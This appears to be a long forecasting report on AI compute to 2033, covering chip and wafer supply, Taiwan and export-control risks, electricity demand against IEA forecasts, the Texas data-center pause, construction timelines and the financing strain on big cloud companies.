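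| Growth in annual sales | Total sold by end of 2033, in H100-equivalents | Advanced wafers for AI in 2033, high assumption | Advanced wafers for AI in 2033, low assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 1 billion | 0.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 2 times a year | 7 billion | 2.3 million | 12 million |
| 2.5 times a year | 34 billion | 14 million | 71 million |

The high assumption looks optimistic. SemiAnalysis's phone calculation implies about 14 TPU v7s per wafer, or 32 H100-equivalents, while the average AI wafer in 2025 produced about 34. These numbers come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest rapid improvement.

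Known expansion plans are easily enough for the low case, in which sales grow 1.5 times a year. If 3-nanometre output in 2026 is at least as high as in 2025, AI's 60% share will already be more than 800,000 wafers. If sales grow 2.5 times in both 2026 and 2027, they need to grow only 27% a year afterwards to reach the low case's 2033 level. Better chips could provide nearly all of that later growth without any more wafers. The low case would therefore probably require a slump in demand or a serious disruption.

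At the other extreme, growth of 2.5 times a year until 2033 would require at least 3.5 times the world's 2025 supply of advanced wafers for AI alone, and possibly 19 times, which is far more than any announced plan would supply.

Doubling every year is harder to rule in or out. The forecasts of TSMC's 2027 capital spending are 21–45% above the midpoint of its 2026 budget. If capacity grows at the same rate as spending, and computing power per wafer grows 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, total computing power grows 1.6 to 2.3 times a year. In January, TSMC forecast that its AI revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year over five years. Combined with a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in computing per dollar, that also gives roughly a doubling each year. Wei said in July that the outlook had become stronger, but he wouldn't give a new number.

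This growth would be hard to sustain, though. If TSMC spent $90 billion in 2027 and raised that by 45% every year, it would spend about $840 billion in 2033, nearly five times its 2026 revenue. At the low end, spending that started at $75 billion and grew 21% a year would reach about $235 billion, which is at least imaginable.

A reasonable central case is for sales to grow 2.5-fold in each of 2026 and 2027, double in 2028, and grow 1.6-fold a year after that. This gives about 4.6 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2033. The 1.6 is a judgment, and it corresponds to making 23% more wafers a year under the low assumption about improvement per wafer. With 1.4-fold growth after 2028, the total would be about 2.9 billion. These totals include all chips made, whether or not there is power to run them.

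There is little evidence about chip production after 2028. The last scheduled 3-nanometre fabs open in 2028, ASML's extra capacity should arrive the same year, and TSMC has given no budget beyond 2026. But today's plans don't cap production in 2033, because a fab takes two to three years to build, and one that TSMC approves in 2030 could be producing chips by then.

### Taiwan, export controls and China

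TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI processors, most of them in Taiwan, and plans to build 13 of its next 18 or 19 fabs there. A war, blockade or major earthquake could stop most new supply at once. Chips already in data centers elsewhere would keep working, but the total number of chips would grow more slowly. If the total is doubling every year, a one-year halt followed by a return to the same growth leaves half as many chips in 2033. A three-year halt, about as long as it takes to replace a fab, leaves an eighth, or roughly 600 million instead of 5 billion. A forecaster should give such a halt its own probability, because slightly lower growth in every year would not represent it well.

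Export controls mostly affect where chips go. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. Under American policy, H200 exporters have to show that sales to China won't reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

Chips also reach China despite the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the compute in the country. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes a likely route through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

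China's production is small by comparison, and estimates of it conflict. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 200,000 Ascend chips a quarter in 2025, or 800,000 for the year, which is four times the ceiling that US official Jeffrey Kessler gave for Huawei's production. Some of the gap may be chips that Huawei assembled from stockpiled parts, and Epoch AI warns against taking its ranges for Huawei too literally. By its estimate, Huawei sold about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, or 4% of the world total.

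Huawei aimed to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, equivalent to about 460,000 H100s. Google received TPUs with more than four times that computing capacity in the third quarter alone. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese output could grow quickly from its low base, but Chinese companies can't buy EUV machines, and export controls also restrict their supply of HBM. Even if Huawei sold ten times as much in 2028 as in 2025, it would sell about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of world sales in the central case. Chinese production is therefore unlikely to change the world total much before the 2030s, although it matters a great deal for how much AI China can run.

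## Projecting electricity for AI to 2033

The central chip forecast of 4.6 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2033 does not account for whether there will be enough electricity to run them. Checking this requires knowing how much power each H100-equivalent draws, including the servers, networking and cooling around the chip, and how fast that figure is falling.

### From chips to gigawatts

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its compute in gigawatts (GW) over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips lay behind each figure, and dividing power by chips gives the last column:

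| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 1.1 |

The 90% interval for the 2025 chip count runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, so the power per H100-equivalent that year could be from 0.9 to 1.5 kilowatts. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which draw about 1,000 watts each and are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, provide a rough check. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building, which gives 2.5 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, or 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

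By that method, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, or 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent. This is more than OpenAI's figure per H100-equivalent, probably because older chips make up a larger share of the world's stock than of OpenAI's.

In the table, power per H100-equivalent falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year. This isn't independent evidence of efficiency, because Epoch AI worked out the number of chips partly from the power. Its separate analysis of chip specifications finds that leading AI chips have become 1.4 times as efficient each year, and a broader set of chips 1.26 times. At 1.4 times a year,

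power per H100-equivalent in 2033 = 1.1 kilowatts ÷ 1.4⁸ ≈ 0.075 kilowatts.

The previous section's simplest projections, of 0.5, 5 and 30 billion H100-equivalents, would then need about 37, 370 and 2,200 GW.

This shortcut gives too low an answer because it treats every chip in use in 2033 as if it were made that year. A chip sold in 2029 will still draw as much power in 2033 as it did when it was new. The last column below applies each year's efficiency to the chips sold that year, starting from 1.1 kilowatts in 2025, and adds 30 GW for the chips that already exist. It assumes that nobody retires any.

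| Annual sales growth | H100-equivalents sold by end of 2033 | Power if all were 2033 chips | Power by year of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1 billion | 76 GW | 190 GW |
| Central case | 4.6 billion | 340 GW | 690 GW |
| 2 times | 7 billion | 510 GW | 840 GW |
| 2.5 times | 34 billion | 2,600 GW | 3,500 GW |

The world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). That is an average of 3,700 GW. The fastest case would need nearly all of this, which rules it out about as firmly as the wafer count did. The central case would need up to 19% of the world's current generation. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.26 a year, the central case would need about 1,200 GW, so the efficiency trend matters as much as the choice between most of these rows.

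The figures in the table are for capacity, and a data center rarely draws all the power it could. Operators add servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. AI sites probably use more of their capacity than ordinary data centers, but their average draw will still be below the figures in the table.

### The IEA and EPRI forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes widely used energy statistics, expects much less growth. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by all data centers will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh, with AI sites responsible for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related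 Investment By 2030* (2026). Using 1,000 TWh in a year requires an average of 114 GW. The forecast has changed little since 2025, when the IEA expected 945 TWh.

The IEA starts its projection from shipments of AI servers. It also uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites. Their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW once the sites are finished. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the outlook, puts the capacity of all the world's data centers at 120 GW, with another 120 GW to come by the end of the decade.

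The central chip forecast requires more capacity than the IEA projects. It implies about 170 GW for AI alone by the end of 2028 and 340 GW by the end of 2030. Even if AI has about 50 GW of today's capacity and gets all the capacity the IEA expects to be added, it would reach 170 GW only in 2030, two years later.

The gap doesn't prove that power will run short, because the IEA's forecast isn't a limit on electricity supply. The agency lowered its forecast to allow for shortages of memory and packaging as well as power equipment, so the gap may be partly because it expects fewer chips. The IEA does see room for higher demand after 2030, once suppliers have had time to expand.

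*Scaling Intelligence*, by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute that works mainly for electric utilities, makes a narrower forecast: the largest single training run will draw 4–16 GW in 2030. Epoch and EPRI start with training compute, which has grown 4–5 times a year. They divide that growth by the improvement in chip efficiency and by growth in the length of training runs, since a longer run can do the same work with fewer chips. Many runs already last more than 100 days, so they expect length to grow only 10–20% a year. Combining this estimate with the historical trend in power gives growth of 2.2–2.9 times a year, from just over 100 MW when they wrote.

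Epoch AI and EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply 16 GW for a training run. Developers could split the run across several sites, as Google DeepMind has already done, so the power would not have to come from one place. Epoch AI and EPRI also call more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide "plausible" by 2030, including more than 50 GW in the United States. Their global figure is closer to the IEA's forecast than to the central chip forecast.

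### Requests, plans and construction

Newspapers often quote much larger numbers than these. Most of them count requests or plans.

| What is counted | GW |
|---|---|
| Requests by large users to join the Texas grid, August 2026 | 474 |
| Requests that the Texas grid operator put in its top tier, September 2026 | 66 |
| Gas plants planned for US data centers, August 2026 | 180 |
| On-site power proposed at data centers, nearly all in the US | 70 |
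| On-site power under construction | 5.6 |
| IEA forecast of new data-center capacity worldwide by 2030 | 120 |

Developers ask for more electricity than they will use because a request costs little compared with a data center and a place in the queue is valuable. Some apply at several sites for a project they'll build once. Texas now makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. To enter the first group study by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, they also had to put up $50,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a gigawatt, enough to discourage pure speculators but probably not a large technology company that wants to keep its options open.

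ERCOT sorted the requests in September, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It conditionally put 204 projects in the top tier and 158 projects, requesting 128 GW, in a second tier. It excluded another 373 projects, requesting 302 GW, from the study. So only about 13% of the power requested by the sorted projects made the top tier, and even the top-tier projects may never be built.

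Britain has a milder version of the same problem. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, 140 proposed data centers there could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

Construction figures have the opposite fault because they leave out projects that will start next year and still finish by 2030. They therefore give a minimum for 2030 and are of almost no use for forecasting 2033. On-site gas shows how wide the range can be, with 5.6 GW under construction, 70 GW proposed, and an IEA forecast of 15–27 GW in use by 2030.

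### How long the supply takes

The IEA forecasts that world electricity demand will grow about 3.6% a year to 2030 (Down To Earth, *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*). At that rate, average generation would rise by about 130 GW a year for all uses combined. The central chip forecast adds 26 GW of AI capacity in 2026, which the world can absorb. It adds 88 GW in 2030 and about 130 GW in 2033, when AI would need most of the growth in generation unless generation expands faster.

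Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity over the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten. But much of this will be solar, whose output averages only a fraction of its rated capacity over a year.

Gas plants can run day and night, which suits data centers, but they need turbines, and turbine orders jumped 70% in 2025. The newsletter writer currentclimatedp reports in *The IEA Weighs in* that the IEA puts lead times at five years for a gas turbine and two to three for a transformer, which changes the voltage between the grid and the data center. Manufacturers are expanding existing factories a little but building few new ones because they fear a glut, as memory makers did.

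The power then has to reach the site, and new high-voltage lines often take longer than turbines because the builder needs land and permits along the whole route. According to Infobae, more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large users are waiting for a grid connection worldwide. The IEA thinks annual grid spending has to rise by about half, from $400 billion, to meet demand in 2030.

A developer can build a large AI data center in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. So a company that orders the building and the turbine on the same day could wait three years for the turbine after the building is finished. Lead times are less of an obstacle for 2033, since a turbine ordered in 2028 would arrive in time. The number of turbine and transformer factories that exist by then matters more, and their owners have to decide on those factories in the next few years.

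### Ways round the grid

The most popular way to avoid the grid queue is to generate power on site, usually with gas. A plant that serves only one customer can't draw on other plants when a turbine fails, so the IEA calculates that developers have to build 30–70% more capacity than the data center uses. The extra capacity makes the power more expensive and uses up more of the scarce turbines. A company that already has turbines can start sooner than the grid would allow, but the IEA doubts that on-site gas is faster for the industry as a whole.

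Batteries are quicker to install, and AI sites need some anyway because their power demand can swing by more than half within a second. The IEA expects data centers to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. Batteries store electricity but don't generate it, so they help where the grid has enough power for most of the year but runs short on a few hot afternoons. Their cost rises with the number of hours they have to cover, so covering an afternoon is far cheaper than covering a week.

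Flexible demand uses the same spare power without storing it. The data center accepts a "non-firm" connection, meaning that the grid operator may cut its supply at peak times, and in return it connects sooner. If the operator cut a site off completely for 100 hours a year, the owner would lose 1.1% of its compute, while waiting a year for a firm connection would mean losing all of that year's compute. Texas has made some flexibility compulsory. A 2025 law will let ERCOT order large sites with backup generators to reduce their draw in an emergency, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). How much flexibility helps elsewhere depends on how many hours a year the local grid is short of power and whether it has enough lines to reach the site.

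Building data centers abroad avoids American grid queues, but other countries have queues too. Planned data centers in Denmark and Finland far exceed what those countries' grids can support. The IEA also notes that attackers have targeted data centers in conflict zones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway. Over the same period, it reached its goal of 10 GW of American capacity years early, including 3 GW contracted in 90 days. Much of that capacity has not been built yet, but OpenAI evidently thought it could get power in the United States.

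### A hard limit or a price

Some people think AI companies can get the power they need by paying more for it, because electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. A B200 rented for about $5.04 an hour in March 2026. Including its share of cooling and other equipment, it draws about 2.5 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly ordinary American industrial rate, that costs 20 cents an hour, or 4% of the rent. Even at five times that rate, electricity would cost only a fifth of the current rent. AI companies can therefore outbid almost any other user for power, much as they outbid phone makers for wafers.

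The opposing view is that a higher bid doesn't produce a turbine any sooner if the factory is full, and that the grid allocates its connections by queue and by regulation. Here the relevant cost is delay. One gigawatt runs about 400,000 B200s, which would bring in $17.7 billion a year at that rent. The electricity costs about $700 million. Each month of delay therefore loses about $1.5 billion in rent, as much as two years of electricity. (The loss is smaller if the owner can put the chips somewhere else.)

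Each side is right about a different period. Until about 2029, the supply of turbines and large transformers is mostly fixed, so a high price mainly determines who gets them. By 2033, high prices can also pay for new factories, but only if manufacturers expect those prices to last. OpenAI's British decision shows that price matters in the short run too, because a company short of chips will put the ones it has wherever power is cheapest.

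Some evidence suggests that delays are already common. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* says roughly half of the US data centers due to open are late or cancelled, partly for lack of electrical components. The article is hostile and its account is second-hand, and a late data center may still open, so the figure doesn't support a precise estimate. It should also be weighed against the tenfold growth in two years that the IEA measured from satellite images.

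Outbidding other users works best while AI uses a small share of electricity. At 1,000 TWh in 2030, data centers would use about 3% of the world's electricity. If AI alone needed 15% or 20%, AI companies would be bidding against households and factories, and voters might object.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center trying to join the Texas grid. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, paused its group study and its approvals to switch on data centers of 75 MW or more. Texas had been one of the easiest places in America to build data centers, but requests to join its grid had passed five times its record peak demand of 91 GW. The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

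In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. That second pause ended in mid-November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon had an air permit for a $24 billion site. But the National Law Review found no sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections, although some news reports had taken the return of permits to mean that the whole freeze was over. Without a grid connection, a permit is useful mainly to sites that generate their own power.

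By December 3, 95% of the projects had answered the audit, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish by December 10 and present its findings a week later. By then the pause would have lasted more than four months.

A longer halt could follow. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in November's election, has promised a moratorium on data centers when she takes office in January, until legislators write stricter rules. She may change her plan in office, and developers could move some projects to other states. Still, the top tier of the Texas queue alone equals more than half of the new capacity the IEA forecasts worldwide. A forecaster should treat a political halt in a major region as a separate risk, like a halt in Taiwan, although one in Texas would be much easier to reverse.

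### What a power shortage would cost in compute

If AI's electricity supply reaches the 170 GW implied by the IEA's forecast for 2030, and then grows by a third each year as new factories open, it will be about 400 GW at the end of 2033. This estimate is a judgment, and anything from 300 to 500 GW seems reasonable. The chips in the central forecast would need 690 GW by then. They would already need about 170 GW by the end of 2028, so on these numbers electricity would become the binding constraint by that date.

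Owners would lose a smaller share of their compute than of their power, because they would switch off their oldest chips first. In the central case, chips sold before 2030 use 36% of the power in 2033 but do only 13% of the computing. The next table shows how much of the central case's compute could run if owners kept only their newest chips on.

| Power available for AI in 2033 | Efficiency improves 1.4 times a year | Efficiency improves 1.26 times a year |
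|---|---|---|
| 300 GW | 71% | 38% |
| 400 GW | 83% | 48% |
| 500 GW | 92% | 58% |

With 400 GW and the faster improvement, a power shortage of about 40% reduces compute by only 17%, which is less than half a year of growth at that point. With the slower improvement, the loss is about half the compute. Owners would also have to scrap working chips after three or four years. Owners who expected this would probably order fewer chips.

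## Projecting data-centre construction and its financing

AI can use chips and electricity only after someone builds a data center to bring them together, and all three need financing. The biggest cloud companies now spend more than their businesses bring in, so money could run short before chips or power does.

### How a gigawatt site gets built

A developer starts by securing land, permits and a source of power. Builders then clear the land and put up the first of several buildings. Once the roof is on, they finish the interior and install the cooling, servers and network. Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, assumes these last steps take 150 days. The early buildings operate while later ones are still under construction.

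OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, where construction began in 2024, is a typical example. Epoch AI estimates that it had 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December, 510,000 in May 2026 and just over a million by November.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years. Facility power includes cooling and is 20–50% more than the servers alone can draw. Smaller sites can be built much faster. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

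Construction time alone won't limit AI in 2033, since developers can start as late as 2030 on most sites that open that year.

### What holds sites up

*Data Centre Trends 2026*, by the construction consultancy Soben, suggests that the biggest constraint over the next 12 months may be a shortage of skilled people, such as electrical contractors, project managers and the experts who test a site before it opens. Soben sells this kind of expertise, but the claim is plausible because so many companies are building at once.

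Late equipment can also keep a finished building from opening. Electrical transformers take so long to arrive that a developer may have to order them before construction starts. Servers also need cooling, and Epoch AI pushes back its estimate of a site's opening date if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet.

Permits are harder to plan for. Federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018 for projects that needed one. Local opponents can also use the permit process to try to stop a site, and the Texas pause showed that a state can hold up many sites at once.

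Epoch AI's old forecasts give a rough measure of these delays combined. In November 2025 it expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. A year later, three had: Colossus 2, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, and Abilene. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta were probably still at about 0.8 GW, six to eight months after their forecast dates, though the power estimates are often off by a fifth or more, so either could already have passed 1 GW. Epoch AI also expected Microsoft to finish its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by September 2027, and now expects it to finish in the second quarter of 2028.

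In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 (money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centers) from $175 billion to $170 billion. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Microsoft had the money but couldn't spend it on time because outside companies were late in delivering capacity.

### Announced, under construction and operating

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts proposals for data centers of more than 100 MW. Developers announced 36 GW in 2021–2023, 89 GW in 2024 and 181 GW in 2025, nearly 60% of it for AI. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that proposals in the first half of 2026 kept pace with 2025.

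Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, expects developers to build half of the proposed sites, and half of those to reach their planned power. It therefore expects a quarter of the announced capacity to be used. Of the projects announced in 2021–2024, 12% had at least one part running by January 2026, and 51% were cancelled, stalled, delayed or uncertain.

| Stage | GW | What the figure covers |
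|---|---|---|
| Announced | 306 | Data centers over 100 MW, worldwide, 2021–2025 |
| Announced and likely to be used | 77 | A quarter of the above |
| Under construction or due to follow | 33 | Remaining capacity at the 93 AI sites the IEA tracks, September 2026 |
| Operating | 20 | 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, November 2026 |

The last two figures leave out many sites. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracked held 44% of the world's AI compute, which would put total operating capacity at roughly 45 GW.

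The chips in the central forecast would need about 170 GW by the end of 2028. If untracked sites are adding as much capacity as the tracked ones, today's construction would bring the total to about 110 GW. Developers would then have to start another 60 GW soon enough to finish it by the same date. That is possible at the construction speeds above, but leaves little room for delays.

### The largest sites

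The record for the largest AI data center by computing power has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten records, and when it varied the data to allow for errors, it got growth rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

The largest site at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. Extending the trend line to that date gives about 1.45 million, so the trend has held so far. But Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100-equivalents should open around the start of 2028. The trend line reaches about 5.3 million by then, so the larger site would be 30% below it.

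The record for power has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.3 a year, which means it doubles every ten months. The faster rate, 3.3 a year, is 1.4 times as high, and the efficiency of leading chips also improves by a factor of 1.4 a year.

Pilz and co-authors found a slower trend in April 2025, using data from 2019 onward on more than 500 AI supercomputers. According to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, the leading system's chip count grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, its hardware cost by a factor of 1.9 and its power requirement by a factor of 2. If those trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

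Extending these trends back 3.5 years from June 2030 gives the values they imply for late 2026. The Colossus 2 figures below are estimates from its 1,246 MW of server power. They assume $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, 40% extra power for cooling and other equipment, and chips 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| | Trend for late 2026 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 390,000 | 590,000 |
| Hardware cost | $21 billion | $37 billion |
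| Power | 0.8 GW | 1.7 GW |

Colossus 2 is about a year ahead of the trend on all three measures, but that lead may not last. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should need about 2.7 GW in mid-2028, including cooling. The trend for that date is 2.25 GW, so Fairwater would be only about three months ahead.

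### Spending has passed cash flow

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion to build, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said it can cost as much as $50 billion.

Until 2026 the big cloud companies could pay for data-centre construction out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any. Epoch AI calculated in June that their capital expenditure was growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, so capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter, which it did. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion. In the same period a year earlier they had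 a surplus of $143.5 billion.

The next table gives figures for the four largest spenders, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Capital expenditure, Q3 | Free cash flow, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

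A $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of TPUs for sale made Alphabet's figure worse than its AI spending alone would have.

The five companies have already raised extra cash the easiest way, by cutting share buybacks 83% to $13.6 billion, and have little left to cut. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Alphabet raised $29 billion of debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from chip companies, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and perhaps to recover by 2029.

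### The revenue needed

Epoch AI estimates that a data center with 1 GW of server power costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including the cost of building it, spread over its life. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. If all of it went to AI data centers, it would buy 13.4 GW and add $114 billion a year in costs.

Revenue is growing fast enough to cover that. The three companies' cloud businesses took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, up from about $71 billion a year earlier, based on figures in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Annualised, that is an increase of $157 billion. But some of it has to pay for staff and ordinary cloud services, and some comes from AI labs that are spending their investors' money.

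The result also depends on how long the chips last. If companies have to replace them after three years, the yearly cost rises to $13 billion per gigawatt, or $174 billion in total, which is more than the new revenue. A power shortage that made owners scrap chips after three or four years would therefore also make data centres harder to finance.

In a gloomier estimate, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia calculated that AI companies needed $600 billion of revenue a year to justify their spending, when they were earning $50–100 billion (cited in Dubach, *AI Capex Arms Race*). Revenue has grown a great deal since the start of 2026, with Anthropic's alone rising from about $9 billion a year to more than $47 billion by May.

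### Whether money will bind

Anthropic's case suggests money isn't yet the tightest limit. It announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to it.

Most of this debt funds chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last, pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion funds five data centers, with similar support from Google.

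Executives from three smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, discussed financing at a panel held by The Information, which described capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck. Both views can be right, since a small cloud company often has no Broadcom or Google to guarantee its loans. The guarantees would also be less reliable if AI revenue fell, because Anthropic and its guarantors would suffer at the same time, and Google's parent already has negative free cash flow.

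Money looks more likely to become a limit after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives analysts' average forecast of capital spending by the big cloud companies: $777 billion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2027, and then almost no growth until 2030. If AI spending stayed flat after 2027 and computing power per dollar kept improving by a factor of 1.3 each year, the central chip forecast for 2033 would fall from 4.6 billion to about 1.5 billion H100-equivalents. Those chips would need about 325 GW, near the low end of the likely electricity supply, so money would be a tighter limit than power by 2033.

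Analysts have recently underestimated spending by a wide margin. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July (The Next Web, 2026). Amazon already says it will spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026.

The hardest year to finance in the central forecast is 2028, when chip sales double. Spending would have to rise 54%, from $1.1 trillion to $1.7 trillion. If operating cash flow keeps growing 23% a year, the big five will have about $1.1 trillion, so they and their partners would have to raise about $600 billion from outside that year. After 2028, spending would have to grow only 23% a year, the same rate as cash flow. A forecaster who doubts that investors would supply so much should lower the 2028 figure first.

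### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

Frontier labs' compute has been growing faster than the world's stock of chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes the difference to the labs' growing share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

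A lab can increase its compute by renting chips that already exist. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Until then, xAI had been its main user, so the deal moved compute from one lab to the other without adding to the world total.

Suppose the two labs start with 20% and grow 4 times a year while the world grows 3 times. Their share rises by a third each year, so

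share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ.

This gives 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after just under five. They would reach 100% before the end of the sixth year, and after that could grow only as fast as the world total. The rising share is a one-time gain, like the one AI companies get by outbidding phone makers for wafers.

That date is earlier under the central chip forecast because the world total grows more slowly each year. In the table, both labs start with 20% of all AI chips sold.

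| End of year | World total, in H100-equivalents | Two labs at 4 times a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 4 million | 20% |
| 2026 | 54 million | 16 million | 30% |
| 2027 | 138 million | 64 million | 46% |
| 2028 | 307 million | 256 million | 83% |
| 2029 | 577 million | 1,024 million | impossible |

If the labs start with a 15% share, they reach 63% at the end of 2028 and still hit 100% during 2029. In practice, their growth would probably slow earlier, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it for advertising, recommendations and their own models.

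Once the labs' share stops rising, fourfold annual growth would require total capital expenditure to more than double every year, from around $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would keep adding more and better chips for years.

### Longer lead times

Epoch AI has also argued that scaling slows as projects get bigger, because larger projects take longer to complete. A lab can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and a site costing $10–30 billion takes two to three. At around $300 billion, the lab needs new chip factories, which take four to five years including permits.

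Investors would be reckless to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, so they pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next. Epoch AI started from OpenAI's compute, worth about $15 billion and growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. If each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, it would reach that value around 2035 instead.

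Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds a year of delay, but it says the figure could be as low as four months. It also notes that builders can work much faster than usual, as xAI did with Colossus, and that investors may find ways to judge a model's value before its release.

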